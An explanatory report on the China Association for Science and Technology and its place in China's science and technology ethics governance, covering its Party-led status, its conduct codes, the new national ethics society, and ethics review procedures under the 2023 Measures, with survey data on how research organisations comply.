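# The China Association for Science and Technology in China's System of Science and Technology Ethics Governance

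## What CAST is and where it sits in the ethics system

The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) is the official umbrella organisation for China's scientific and engineering societies. The national societies for fields such as computing and medicine belong to it, local associations carry out its work across the country, and it runs much of China's popular science. It also has a role in science and technology ethics, the term Chinese policy uses for the values and rules of conduct that research and technology development must follow. In 2023 CAST and nine other bodies issued the Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial), or 2023 Measures, the country's general rules for the ethics review of research projects. In March 2026 it was also one of ten signatories of the 2026 AI Measures, which apply such review to artificial intelligence. CAST signed both documents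 alongside ministries, but it is a mass organisation, a different type of Chinese institution from a regulator.

### A mass organisation under the Party

In Chinese political usage, a mass organisation is a Party-led body that organises one part of the population. The trade union federation organises workers, the Communist Youth League organises the young, and CAST organises people who work in science and technology. CAST took its present form in September 1958, when a federation of natural science societies merged with an association for popularising science, both dating from 1950. According to CAST's English profile, *About Us*, the two bodies agreed on the merger at a joint congress. *China Association for Science and Technology 2019 Budget*, a domestic CAST document translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), instead mentions the approval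 of the Party's Central Committee.

The two accounts are compatible but differ in emphasis, and CAST's descriptions of its own status differ in the same way. For foreign readers, CAST describes itself as China's "largest non-governmental organization" of scientific and technological professionals. In the budget document, it describes itself as "a people's organization under the leadership of the CPC", the Communist Party of China. The first label is useful abroad because the UN grants consultative status to non-governmental organisations, and CAST has held that status with the UN's Economic and Social Council since 2004. The second label is a much better guide to who runs CAST.

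CAST's National Congress, formally its highest organ, meets every five years. In July 2026, the eleventh congress elected a National Committee of 348 members and amended the charter (Gao, 2026, *中国科协第十一次全国代表大会闭幕*). The new committee then chose Wang Guangqian as chairman. Wang is also a vice-chairman of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), the national political advisory body, of which CAST is a constituent member. The Standing Committee appointed He Junke first secretary of the Secretariat, which runs CAST's daily business (CPPCC, 2026, *Wang Guangqian elected chairman of CAST National Committee*). He Junke is also secretary of CAST's Party group, the leading cell that the Party maintains inside the organisation (Gao, 2026, *中国科协党组研究深入学习宣传贯彻“科协十一大”精神工作*), so he heads both CAST's administration and the Party's leadership within it.

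Cai Qi, who sits on the Party's top decision-making body, the Politburo Standing Committee, addressed the congress on behalf of the Central Committee. He asked Party committees and governments at every level to strengthen and improve their leadership of CAST's work, according to Xinhua's *中国科协第十一次全国代表大会举行第二次全体会议 蔡奇到会祝贺并代表党中央致词* (2026). Wang told the new National Committee to uphold the Party's overall leadership and to serve as a bridge between scientists and the Party and government. CAST's responsibilities include spreading the Party's line among scientists, passing their opinions and demands upward, and defending their legitimate interests.

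### Societies and local associations

CAST's profile lists 210 national member societies, but the page still names Wang's predecessor, Wan Gang, as president, so the number may be out of date. The most recent figures for the whole network come from *履行桥梁纽带职责 服务科技强国建设* (Wen and Liu, 2026), a review of CAST's previous five years by two Xinhua reporters. CAST and its local associations are the supervising bodies for more than 22,000 scientific societies, and the national and provincial societies have nearly 15 million individual members. On these figures, about one in a hundred of the societies is national, and the rest are provincial or local.

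To register, a Chinese social organisation must have a supervising body, an official organisation that sponsors and oversees it. The societies are legally separate from CAST and have their own charters, members and councils, but CAST still has influence over them. In guidance issued after the Party's plenum of October 2020, CAST wanted the Party committee of each society's council to vet leadership elections politically and to examine major matters before the council does: plans, large expenses, large donations, prizes and nominations for honours. The Ministry of Civil Affairs handles registration and annual inspection, and punishes societies that break the law.

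China also allows only one society per field. People's Daily's *坚定走中国特色社会主义群团发展道路 团结动员广大科技工作者建功“十五五”* (2026) defends this as preventing disorderly competition, and adds that societies must in return put the national interest first. The newspaper distinguishes CAST, the single national organisation under Party leadership, from the societies, which scientists form voluntarily. This freedom is limited, because members who dislike how their society handles an ethical question cannot easily register a rival.

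CAST is hard to compare with any body in a Western research system. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) is part of the government and can make rules on its own authority. CAST is outside the government proper, but it draws up a budget as a central department does, with 16 affiliated units that include the China Science and Technology Museum. It also organises its societies to take on work that the government hands over, such as technical standards and the recognition of engineers' qualifications. Outsiders may also confuse CAST with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a research organisation that runs institutes and employs the scientists in them. CAST's strength is its membership and its societies. It is also unlike an independent professional association, which can choose its leaders and take public positions without answering to a ruling party.

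### The gene-edited babies and the National Ethics Committee

The ethics system in which CAST now works took shape after He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the world's first gene-edited babies in November 2018. He had edited the genomes of twin girls as embryos in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. Such changes can pass to later generations. Condemnation was almost universal (Caixin, *How China Is Sharpening Ethics Rules for Scientific Research*, 2023). Investigators in Guangdong province found that the project had relied on a forged ethics review document, and in December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

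Chinese documents often put research integrity and science and technology ethics side by side, but this case shows how they differ. Research integrity means honest conduct, as opposed to fabrication, plagiarism or false authorship. Science and technology ethics also covers whether a project's aims and risks are acceptable in the first place. Forging the document was a breach of integrity. The decision to edit embryos and start a pregnancy with them was an ethical failure because it exposed children to unknown risks for a benefit that doctors could provide by safer means. It would have been unethical even if the paperwork had been genuine. Conversely, a harmless chemistry project with invented data breaches research integrity, though an ethics committee might have found nothing to object to in the plan.

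On 24 July 2019 the Party's Central Commission for Comprehensively Deepening Reform, which Xi Jinping chairs, approved the plan for a National Science and Technology Ethics Committee (some translations, including Caixin's, call it a "Commission"). The committee has since set up subcommittees for the life sciences, medicine and AI. The system that followed the biomedical scandal therefore covers more than biomedicine.

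In March 2023, a reorganisation of Party and state institutions moved authority over the National Ethics Committee from the government to the Party. The Committee had been a coordinating body of the State Council, China's cabinet. It became an academic committee of experts under the leadership of a new Party body, the Central Science and Technology Commission. The same reform plan restructured MOST, which took on the work of the Commission's office and so stayed close to the centre of the system.

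### The division of labour in the 2022 Opinions

A year before that reorganisation, in March 2022, the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the system's basic policy document, the Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics (the 2022 Opinions). CSET's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025) is an English translation. The document is not a statute, and part of its programme is to turn important ethics norms into law later. MOST had called its July 2021 draft "Guiding Opinions", and according to a translator's note in the CSET version, the shorter final title is a step down in authority. But the issuing offices outrank any single ministry, so the change of title probably matters less than it might seem.

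Under the five principles of the Opinions, research and technology development should advance human wellbeing, respect the right to life, uphold fairness and justice, keep risks under reasonable control, and remain open and transparent. Most of the rest of the document assigns responsibilities.

At the top, the National Ethics Committee guides and coordinates the system and draws up a list of activities with high ethical risk. MOST runs its secretariat day to day. Below them, local authorities and the government departments in charge of each sector supervise the organisations in their territory or field. They oversee those organisations' ethics review committees, investigate major cases, and arrange expert re-examination, a second review of high-risk projects that an organisation's own committee has already considered. They must all report regularly to the National Ethics Committee.

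The main responsibility lies with the universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies that carry out the research. Those working in fields such as the life sciences, medicine and AI, where research can raise sensitive ethical questions, must set up an ethics review committee. Projects that involve people or laboratory animals need a committee's approval. An organisation that cannot meet the conditions for having its own committee must commission another organisation's committee to do the review. The 2023 Measures later set out a procedure for applying these brief requirements.

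This arrangement puts review close to people who understand the research, but the organisation that wants a project to go ahead also appoints the people who judge it. The Opinions address this problem only in part, by requiring organisations to let their committees work independently and having outside experts review high-risk projects a second time. A university or company also investigates its own violations first, and the authority above it steps in when the organisation or its head is under suspicion.

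The penalties can be heavy. The responsible department, the funder or the employer may order a project to stop, recover its funding, revoke honours, cancel professional certifications and bar a researcher from government-funded work for a period. Party members also face Party discipline, and criminal cases go to the courts. Scientific societies are not listed among the bodies that can impose penalties.

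Societies have a softer role under the Opinions. They mobilise scientists to take part in ethics governance, promote self-discipline in their fields, cooperate with research organisations and teach the public about ethics. The Opinions also encourage them to set up platforms for discussion, and call for government departments to push societies, universities and companies to get better at spotting ethical risks early. The Opinions' call for a national ethics society took more than four years to carry out. The society was founded at Fudan University in November 2026, with CAST as its supervising body (Wen and Fan, 2026, *推动科技向上向善 中国科技伦理学会成立*).

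### What this leaves for CAST

The 2022 Opinions do not name CAST, and the duties they give to societies are not duties of CAST. The two are connected in practice because CAST supervises the national societies and can press them to do what the Opinions call for. In its guidance, CAST already tells societies to keep strictly to research ethics norms, set up bodies for integrity and self-discipline, and speak up promptly about academic misconduct. But an ethics course organised by a society is the society's own work, and the hospital or university still decides whether a project may start.

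CAST may have a more direct role as a member of the National Ethics Committee. The Opinions give the Committee's member institutions the tasks of writing ethics norms, carrying out review and oversight, and running publicity and education, each according to its responsibilities, but they neither list the members nor divide the tasks among them. CAST co-signed the 2023 Measures and the 2026 AI Measures, which is consistent with membership because members write norms, but a body can co-sign rules without belonging to the Committee. CAST's membership is therefore plausible but cannot be confirmed without a list of members. Even if CAST is a member, its powers would depend on which tasks it was given, and these might be limited to education and include no project review.

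CAST's own ethics task comes from its charter. Under the 2019 wording, which the July 2026 amendments may have changed, CAST is to strengthen self-discipline in the scientific community, promote mechanisms for supervising research integrity, and advance scientific ethics and a good academic atmosphere. That wording does not give CAST the power to approve or stop projects. It is also more definite about integrity, for which it calls for a system of supervision, than about ethics, which CAST is to encourage.

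## CAST's conduct codes, its societies and the new ethics society

CAST's conduct codes of 2007, 2015 and 2017 deal mostly with research integrity. Only a few clauses cover science and technology ethics, and none of the codes gives CAST the power to fine, suspend or dismiss a scientist.

### The 2007 norms

CAST's Standing Committee adopted the Norms of Scientific Ethics for Science and Technology Workers (Trial) on 16 January 2007. The norms apply to members of CAST's national societies and to "other" science and technology workers. "Other" could cover any scientist in China, although CAST has no obvious power over scientists who don't belong to a society.

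Most of the 28 articles concern honest work. Misconduct includes inventing data, altering images, making false claims in grant or job applications, plagiarising, stealing ideas from a manuscript under review, and sending one paper to several journals. It also includes deliberately delaying assessment of a rival's project, retaliating against someone who complains, and lending a society's name to commercial advertising.

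A few duties go beyond integrity. Researchers who study people must protect their rights and privacy and ensure informed consent. Those who discover that their work is harmful should suspend, change or even end it, and notify the department in charge. These duties were more than eleven years old when He Jiankui announced the gene-edited babies. The list of misconduct does not specifically mention breaches of them, though its general clause on violating the conventions of the scientific community may cover them.

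A CAST committee on scientists' ethics and rights monitors compliance. It keeps integrity files on society members, records those involved in misconduct and reports them to CAST. When the committee receives a complaint, it asks a society or another body to establish the facts and propose how to handle the case. Investigators must respect the rights of the accused and protect whoever reported them. The norms list no penalties. An entry in an integrity file might harm a career if an employer or funder saw it, but the norms provide only for a report to CAST.

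### The 2015 "five don'ts"

CAST issued its next code after a peer-review scandal. In March 2015 news broke that the British publisher BioMed Central was retracting 43 papers, 41 of them by Chinese authors, mainly because outside agencies had organised fake peer reviews. CAST's ethics committee contacted the authors and their institutions, and consulted ministries and the publisher. It found that most of the authors had used an agency to submit their papers, and that there was a grey market in editing, submission and ghostwriting. On 23 September CAST sent its national societies a five-point code for publishing in international journals. The societies had until the end of the year to get their members to check past papers and ask for retractions where necessary. Medical societies also had to press the institutions of authors with retracted papers to investigate.

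Two months later the five points reappeared, with far more authority, as the "five don'ts" of publishing academic papers, dated 23 November 2015. Seven bodies issued the document "in accordance with the opinions of central leaders": CAST, the education, science and health ministries, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Chinese Academy of Engineering and the National Natural Science Foundation. *China issues rules banning dishonesty in science publishing* (2015) reports that they made it public on 2 December, and an English translation, CAST's *Notice on “The Five Don’ts of Academic Publishing”* (2015), gives that later date at the top.

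Under the first three rules, scientists may not let a third party write their paper, submit it or change its substance, though they may pay for help with the language. The fourth bans giving false information about peer reviewers. The fifth requires every listed author to have contributed substantially and to have agreed to publication.

The rules cover researchers in general, and the issuers sent them to societies, universities, and local education, science and health authorities. Employers and other responsible institutions investigate researchers whose papers are retracted, punish violations according to their seriousness and report the outcome to the authority above them. The issuers also planned a register of serious dishonesty and a shared blacklist. Societies were required only to educate scientists and defend academic standards, so the power to punish lay almost entirely outside CAST's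 network.

### The 2017 norms and CAST's power over money

Foreign publishers continued to retract Chinese papers in batches, and on 10 July 2017 CAST responded by issuing, on its own, the Self-Discipline Norms for the Moral Conduct of Science and Technology Workers. The norms address all scientists and set out four duties: to serve the country through science, to strive for innovation, to benefit the people and to follow scientific ethics. They also tell scientists to oppose faked data, plagiarism, papers written or submitted by others, and corrupt or crude evaluation of research. Such evaluation includes trading favours on review panels, judging scientists only by the number of their papers, and letting administrative rank influence an assessment. The norms mention science and technology ethics in only one phrase.

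Societies supervise compliance with the norms. CAST also wanted the societies and its local branches to push universities, institutes and hospitals to set up academic ethics committees and investigate misconduct more vigorously. The norms again specify no penalty, so a society would need grounds in its own charter to expel a member.

CAST has more influence over researchers when it controls funding. In March 2026, after the AI conference NeurIPS barred submissions from institutions under US sanctions, CAST announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it would stop funding attendance at that year's conference and stop recognising the conference's papers as representative achievements in applications for CAST projects. This was a response to a sanctions dispute, not an ethics measure. The organisers apologised and changed their policy, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy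 draws confusion, apology* (2026).

### Generative AI in research

None of the three codes mentions generative AI, which became widely used only after CAST wrote them. Some of their rules still apply to it. For example, fabricated data violates the 2007 and 2017 norms whether a person or a program produced it.

It is harder to tell whether the 2015 rules on ghostwriting cover language models. They define a third party as any institution or individual other than the author and the journal, and a language model is neither an institution nor an individual. The rules also require scientists to complete the writing themselves, so a paper written entirely by a model would probably break them, but they do not specify how much help is allowed.

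Other bodies have been more specific. In September 2024 the research ethics committee of the Chinese Academy of Sciences issued eight reminders to the academy's staff and students on the use of AI in research. Staff and students may use AI to follow the literature, polish their language or translate. The committee opposes using AI to generate whole papers or write peer reviews, and passing off generated data as experimental data. Anyone who uses an AI tool should declare its name and version, the date of use and how they used it.

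The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (ISTIC), a state institute, worked with six international publishers, including Elsevier and Springer Nature, on its *Guideline on the Boundaries of AIGC Usage in Academic Publishing 2.0* (2025) ("AIGC" means AI-generated content). CAST is not among the issuers. Version 3.0 followed in December 2025. It allows researchers to collect and summarise references with AI but requires them to check every citation by hand, according to CASAD's *Academics Address Risks of AI Misuse* (2025), a report from the academy's academic divisions. CAST may have given separate instructions to the journals that its societies run, but its general codes do not settle how AI may be used in academic publishing.

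### Lectures, essays and a survey

CAST spreads its rules mainly by teaching them. In September 2011, CAST and the Ministry of Education launched a national campaign of lectures on scientific ethics and good academic conduct for all new postgraduates. According to the campaign's trial teaching outline, eminent scientists would give the lectures every year, so that students would learn the rules at the start of their research. Experts from Tsinghua University, Peking Union Medical College and the Chinese Academy of Sciences wrote the outline, and members of CAST's ethics committee suggested improvements.

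The campaign has since grown to eight sponsors. CAST is listed first, and the others include MOST, the social science and engineering academies and the defence industry regulator. Under CAST's *2026年全国科学道德和学风建设宣讲教育工作要点* (2026), the campaign's work plan for the year, universities and local bodies organise lessons on academic conduct when term begins in September. CAST's provincial associations lead the work in their regions and must send in a summary by 30 November.

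Ethics has become a more explicit part of the campaign. The sponsors' 2023 work plan aimed to raise awareness of ethics governance, and in 2026 they listed ethics alongside research integrity. The campaign is also used for political education. Its first task for 2023 was to spread the message of the Party's most recent national congress.

An essay contest in 2022 brought the subject to a wider public. In a notice dated 24 September, the campaign's office invited entries under the title "Frontier Talks on Science and Technology Ethics" to publicise the 2022 Opinions. Scholars could submit academic papers through twelve journals. The other two categories were opinion pieces of up to 3,000 characters, aimed mainly at researchers and research managers, and popular essays of up to 1,000 characters. The organisers offered 150 ranked prizes, with certificates in CAST's name. They also promised to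 publish the winning opinion pieces and popular essays as a book and to recommend the best for CAST's internal briefings. Such briefings in China usually go to officials, so a good essay might reach policymakers.

It is uncertain how much of this teaching scientists retain. *科技伦理的价值取向及其对国际科技合作的重要作用* (2023), by Liu and Li of CAST's own research institute, gives figures from CAST's 2020 survey of science and technology workers. Only 48.9% of researchers said they knew something about ethics norms. About 40% thought that violations occurred in Chinese science, a marked improvement on 2014, and 78.2% believed that stronger norms would help Chinese research. Asked about particular violations, 58.5% regarded neglect of human subjects' rights as fairly or very harmful, a surprisingly low share so soon after the gene-edited babies case, and 48% thought the same of disregard for animal welfare.

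Liu and Li do not give the sample size, and people are poor judges of their own knowledge. The survey predates the 2022 Opinions, so it cannot show whether later efforts worked. The result is not impressive for a campaign then in its tenth year, but the lectures were for new postgraduates, and many of the researchers surveyed had probably finished their studies before 2011.

### The China Society for Science and Technology Ethics

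The 2022 Opinions called for a national society, which is meant to give ethics governance a stronger base in academic research. On 27 November 2026, CAST announced that it and the Ministry of Civil Affairs had approved the registration of the China Society for Science and Technology Ethics, which CAST supervises. The society held its founding meeting the same day. Its secretariat is at Fudan University in Shanghai. Its first president is Mei Hong, a professor at Peking University and a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

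The society is a voluntary, non-profit association of researchers and institutions that work on ethics and governance, according to Liu Yin's *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理* in Science and Technology Daily (2026). China already had specialists in bioethics, engineering ethics and AI ethics, but according to Wen and Fan they needed to work together more. Mei described the society as a bridge between the natural sciences, engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, according to Xinhua's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026).

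Gao Yali of China Science Daily gives the fullest account of the new ethics society's plans in *中国科技伦理学会成立 梅宏院士担任首任理事长* (2026). The society intends to identify recurring problems in research practice and use this work to support ethics norms, technical standards, government policy and new laws. It will also promote ethics education and take part in international rule-making. These plans include no project reviews, investigations or penalties, so the society will have to rely on the quality of its advice and the willingness of officials and research organisations to take it.

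Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued for more specific guidance at the society's first annual conference, held alongside its founding. Jiang said that the field has enough consensus but too little action, that ethical principles are hard to apply without concrete measures, and that technology changes faster than the rules. Jiang proposed that markets, society and citizens share governance, while the government takes charge of the most important prohibitions.

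The criticism fits the 2022 Opinions well. A committee that must keep risks "under reasonable control" still has to decide how much risk is reasonable. Individual societies have produced more usable rules. For example, the Chinese Society for Cell Biology published a standard in 2022 on the ethics review of human stem cell research that sets out principles, subjects for review, types of review and a procedure. Pan and Yang, two scholars at the University of Science and Technology Beijing, describe it in *以科学共同体实践机制推进科技伦理治理* (2023). The new society could write similar standards for fields that have none, although a society's standard is normally voluntary unless a regulator adopts it.

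### Can a Party-led body criticise?

Ethics governance sometimes needs an organisation that will say publicly that a project the government favours is wrong. CAST, which works under the Party's leadership, is badly placed to do this, and so are societies whose leaders the Party vets. In 2015 the State Council's general office acknowledged a related problem. Its guidance on improving the academic environment listed excessive outside interference among the weaknesses of Chinese academic life and called for more academic autonomy. Under CAST's own 2017 norms, scientists should "listen to the Party and follow the Party" and also oppose the suppression of academic freedom, but the norms include no guidance for scientists who find that these duties conflict.

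CAST treats Party leadership as a reason to act. In its September 2015 notice, it wrote that as a mass organisation under the Party it had an inescapable responsibility to resist misconduct. Liu Yin reported that Wang Jinzhan, a member of CAST's Party group, presented the founding of the ethics society as a way of carrying out the Party leadership's decisions and hoped that it would unite government, academia and industry. Pan and Yang make a more practical case for scientific societies, which extend from the national level down to the counties and can work with companies, universities and hospitals and take their concerns to the government.

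The events of 2015 support the argument about reach. In September, CAST sent its five points only to its own societies. By the end of November, three ministries had signed nearly identical rules, and employers throughout the research system had instructions to punish violators. An independent association might have written an equally good code, but it would have struggled to get this government backing in two months.

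There is less evidence that CAST's network can supply independent criticism. Societies do condemn individual scientists. Pan and Yang recount that the cell biology and genetics societies issued a joint statement the day after the news of the gene-edited babies. The statement was useful, but the societies took little risk in joining a nearly universal condemnation. Publicly objecting to research that the government supported would be a much harder test, and Pan and Yang give no example of a Chinese society doing so.

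Scholars can evidently criticise ethics governance from within the system. Pan and Yang complain that the law does not define the role of societies in ethics governance, that the societies' abilities are weak and that the public hardly knows them. Their article appeared in one of the contest's twelve journals, in a section with the same title as the contest. But the contest's rules required opinion pieces to keep to the "correct political direction", so it is doubtful that scholars could use the same platform to oppose a research programme that the Party had chosen.

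## How ethics review works under the 2023 Measures

CAST and its societies can advise on ethics, but committees and government departments decide whether a particular project may start. The 2023 Measures set out how they make that decision. MOST published the Measures on 8 October 2023, and they took effect on 1 December. According to Xinhua's *China unveils trial guideline on review of sci-tech ethics* (2023), the Measures were a response to unclear responsibilities, nonstandard procedures and imperfect mechanisms in ethics review. CSET has translated the full text as the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023).

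### What CAST signed

Ten bodies issued the Measures. Five are government ministries or commissions: MOST, MIIT, the Ministry of Education, the Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs, and the National Health Commission. Three are the national academies of sciences, social sciences and engineering. The other two are CAST and the Central Military Commission's science and technology committee. The Party's Central Science and Technology Commission agreed to the Measures before their release, according to the Chinese text on MOST's website.

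No article of the Measures names CAST. Article 53 allows scientific societies to write norms and guidelines for ethics review in their own fields, as the cell biologists had already done for stem cells, but does not require them to. MOST guides supervision nationally, publishes the list of high-risk activities, builds the registration platform and interprets the rules. It should listen to the National Ethics Committee on important matters. The other supervisory powers belong to "local" and "relevant" sector departments, which the Measures define as provincial departments and State Council ministries. CAST is neither, so on this wording it cannot oversee a committee, convene experts for a second review or punish a violation.

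Provinces and ministries may also add their own detailed rules. Chongqing's science and technology bureau did so in December 2024 with its *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引* (2024), which makes AI a separate category of work that needs review.

In February 2023 the National Health Commission, the Ministry of Education, MOST and the National Administration of Traditional Chinese Medicine issued *涉及人的生命科学和医学研究伦理审查办法* (2023), a similar set of rules for life science and medical research involving people. They addressed the notice to provincial governments, central government bodies and CAST, and asked them all to organise efforts to implement the rules. In September CAST co-issued the 2023 Measures. Its signature shows that it endorsed them, and makes it easier for CAST to press its societies to follow them. But of the two documents, only the February notice, which CAST did not sign, gives CAST an explicit instruction.

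### Which projects need review, and who reviews them

The 2023 Measures require ethics review of research involving people, including surveys and work with human samples or personal data, and of research involving laboratory animals. They also cover projects that involve neither people nor animals but may create ethical risks for health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. Zhou Weijia, Sun Yue and Zhou Jiyin (2024) point out in their commentary *《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的解读与实施思考* that this provision extends ethics review well beyond medicine. Other laws can require review in further cases.

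The Measures keep the 2022 Opinions' rule that organisations doing ethically sensitive research must have a committee. They do not define "sensitive", so a company has some room to decide that it does not need one. A company without a committee must still commission another organisation's committee, in writing, to carry out the review. The same now applies to a researcher who has no employer.

A committee has at least seven members, who serve renewable terms of up to five years. They must include men and women, people from outside the organisation, and experts in the relevant science and in fields such as ethics and law. The Measures set no minimum number of outsiders, so one would apparently be enough. The organisation provides the staff, offices and money, and must make sure that the committee can work independently.

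### From application to decision

The project leader first assesses the ethical risks, using a method the committee has drawn up. If the project needs review, the leader submits the research plan, the expected risks and the measures to control them, an emergency plan, the sources of funding and declarations of conflicts of interest. The application also includes consent forms, evidence of where samples, data or animals come from, and a written promise to respect ethics and research integrity.

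The committee normally decides at a meeting of at least five members, who must represent the different kinds of expertise and background. It can question the applicant and invite outside advisers, who do not vote. Members consider whether the project has scientific and social value and whether its risks are reasonable relative to its benefits. For research on people, they also check that recruitment is fair, that participants can understand the consent form, and that proper arrangements exist for treating or compensating anyone injured. Animal research must follow the usual principles of replacing animals where possible, using fewer of them and refining the methods.

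The committee can approve the project, approve it with changes, ask for changes and review it again, or reject it with reasons. It generally has 30 days from accepting the application to decide, though it can extend this in special circumstances. An applicant who disagrees can appeal, but only to the same committee.

Under the 2023 Measures, a decision needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present, whereas the February rules require more than half of the entire committee. Zhou and colleagues believe that the newer rule suits organisations outside medicine, especially those with new or small committees. The vote counts only partly support this. In a committee of seven, the February rules require four votes, while the 2023 Measures require four if five members attend and five if everyone does. The difference is greater in large committees. With fifteen members, the February rules require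 eight votes, but under the 2023 Measures four are enough at a meeting of five.

Two committee members can review a project under a simplified procedure if its risks are no greater than those of daily life or a health check-up. The procedure also covers small changes to an approved plan and follow-up reviews of projects that have not changed much. The two reviewers cannot reject a project themselves. The case goes to a full meeting if they disagree, have doubts or reach a negative opinion, or if a member asks for a full meeting.

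In a public emergency, the committee should generally finish its review within 72 hours, including any second review by experts. If no member knows the field, the committee must invite a specialist to advise. Organisations may not use an emergency as an excuse to skip review or lower its standards.

After approving a project, the committee reviews it again, generally at least once a year, and can suspend or end it. Project leaders must report changes that may affect the ethical risks. Projects with foreign partners must pass the reviews that each partner's country requires, while Chinese organisations working together may agree to recognise one another's review results.

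### Expert re-examination

Expert re-examination ("expert reconsideration" in CSET's translation) applies to projects on a published list of high-risk activities. The list has seven entries. Four concern biology and medicine:

- creating new species with a major effect on human health, values or the environment;
- putting human stem cells into animal embryos or fetuses and growing them into animals in the womb;
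- basic research that alters the genetic material of human germ cells, fertilised eggs or early embryos;
- clinical studies of invasive brain-computer interfaces for neurological and mental illnesses.

The other three concern AI in a broad sense, including systems that merge humans and machines. MOST can change the list as needed.

The organisation's own committee decides whether a project is on the list and reviews it first. If the committee approves, the organisation applies to the provincial department or the ministry in charge of its sector. That authority convenes at least five experts, including specialists in the field and in areas such as ethics and law. Members of the organisation's committee may not take part, and the experts must declare any direct interest in the project.

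The panel checks whether the committee's opinion complies with the law and ethics requirements, and whether the committee assessed the risks and safeguards reasonably. The panel must consider the needs of technological development and the state of Chinese science, which gives the experts some reason to be lenient. They can only agree or disagree, and either opinion needs the support of two-thirds of the whole panel. The department normally replies within 30 days.

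The organisation's committee then makes the formal decision based on the experts' opinion. If the experts refuse a project, the committee can hardly approve it, because starting a listed project that has not passed re-examination is a violation. Approved projects have a follow-up review at least every six months and must be re-examined if their risk changes significantly. Re-examination is not required for an activity that already needs state approval if ethics is a condition of that approval.

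Provinces have had to find the experts. Zhou and colleagues report that Sichuan's science and technology department, for example, asked institutions to nominate people with a senior professional title or a doctorate for a provincial expert pool.

### Registration and penalties

An organisation must register a new ethics review committee on MOST's national platform within 30 days of setting it up. After a listed high-risk project is approved, the organisation has 30 days to register the project's plan and the results of both reviews. By 31 March each year, it must report on the committee's work and on its listed projects. ISTIC's manual for the platform, *国家科技伦理管理信息登记平台建设项目用户操作手册* (2023), describes separate processes for committees and listed activities.

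MOST therefore has no central record of each ordinary project. The February rules are stricter, since they require medical researchers and their institutions to upload every approved study to a separate health research system before it begins. Zhou and colleagues complain that the platforms overlap and that it is unclear whether a hospital and a non-medical partner must both register a joint project.

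Violations under the 2023 Measures include forging approval documents, starting work without approval, going beyond what the committee approved and obstructing a review. Committee members can also be punished for falsifying material, favouritism or neglect of duty. The Measures leave penalties to whichever authority has jurisdiction under other laws and rules, and set no fines or bans of their own. Serious cases can lead to civil or criminal liability.

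MOST's revised rules on misconduct, *科学技术活动违规行为调查处理规定* (2026), have been in force since 20 March 2026. They allow authorities to bar scientists from government-funded research, for up to three years in milder cases and permanently in the worst. Plagiarism leads to a ban regardless of the harm done, but lying in an application or concealing a technology's risks leads to one only if it causes considerable harm or a large enough loss of public money. For breaches of ethics, the rules refer authorities to the Law on Progress of Science and Technology and similar laws, although investigators may still follow the procedure in the rules. Authorities may also inform the mass organisations and societies to which an offender belongs, which could bring a case to CAST's attention, but only after another body has decided it.

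Published punishments are easier to find for integrity offences than for breaches of ethics review. In January 2026, Shanghai's science and technology commission republished a batch of decisions by the National Natural Science Foundation in *关于转发国家自然科学基金委案件通报（2026年第一批）的通知* (2026). The foundation barred one academic from applying for its grants for five years for lobbying potential reviewers on behalf of other applicants. Without similar notices for ethics review, or a public count of registered committees, it is hard to tell how strictly authorities enforce the 2023 Measures.

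### A survey of 313 organisations

The best evidence on how organisations apply the rules comes from a survey commissioned by CAST's own research institute, the National Academy of Innovation Strategy, and run by the China National Center for Biotechnology Development. Xia Ting, Wang Liqi and Ge Haitao (2026) report the results in *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设*. The journal lists Xia and Ge as working at the CAST institute and Wang at the biotechnology centre.

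The questionnaire went to organisations that had held national research projects in biomedicine and population health since the five-year plan that began in 2016. People in charge of ethics at each organisation filled it in between May and July 2024, about half a year after the Measures took effect. The researchers received 386 responses and kept 313 after removing duplicates and organisations in unrelated fields.

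| | Health institutions | Universities | Research institutes | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations surveyed | 53 | 99 | 72 | 89 |
| Have ethics rules | 100% | 94.9% | 86.1% | 52.8% |
| Have an ethics review committee | 100% | 86.9% | 77.8% | 19.1% |
| Share of committees with fewer than seven members | 0% | 11.6% | 16.1% | 76.5% |
| Have discussed ethics governance with societies or associations | 47.2% | 21.2% | 11.1% | 1.1% |

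Companies are far behind. Only 17 of the 89 had a committee, and only four of those committees met the minimum size. More than three in ten companies had never held ethics training. Committees at universities and research institutes also had too few members with a background in ethics, law or sociology.

A company without its own committee may still comply with the rules, because it can use another organisation's. Drug companies mostly rely on hospitals to review their clinical trials, according to Zhou and colleagues, who doubt that anyone reviews the earlier laboratory work. In the survey, 84 of the 89 companies said they assessed the risks of their research in some way, but the respondents had an obvious reason to make their own organisations look careful.

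The sample probably makes ethics review nationwide look better than it is. Organisations that win national biomedical grants have more experience of ethics review than most, and the survey largely missed AI companies with no medical work. Zhou and colleagues believe that most institutes and companies in AI and other new technologies had no ethics committee, and that some knew about the requirement and avoided it, but they give no figures.

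The survey results also reflect poorly on CAST's network. Only 55 of the 313 organisations had discussed ethics governance with a society or association, and only one of those 55 was a company. Xia and colleagues recommend that scientific societies do more to write ethics codes and organise expert risk assessments. This advice suits the institute's parent body, but it also fits the data, since many respondents wanted more contact with societies and other organisations.

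### Can organisations judge their own projects?

Self-review creates a conflict of interest because the university appoints the committee, pays for its staff, and benefits if the project brings in money or prestige. Zhou and colleagues describe committees that stamp grant applications because the deadlines leave no time for a proper review. They say some of these projects receive no real review after they win funding either. The commentary does not measure how common this is. During the survey's fieldwork, some organisations also complained of inconsistent standards, opaque procedures and gaps in follow-up.

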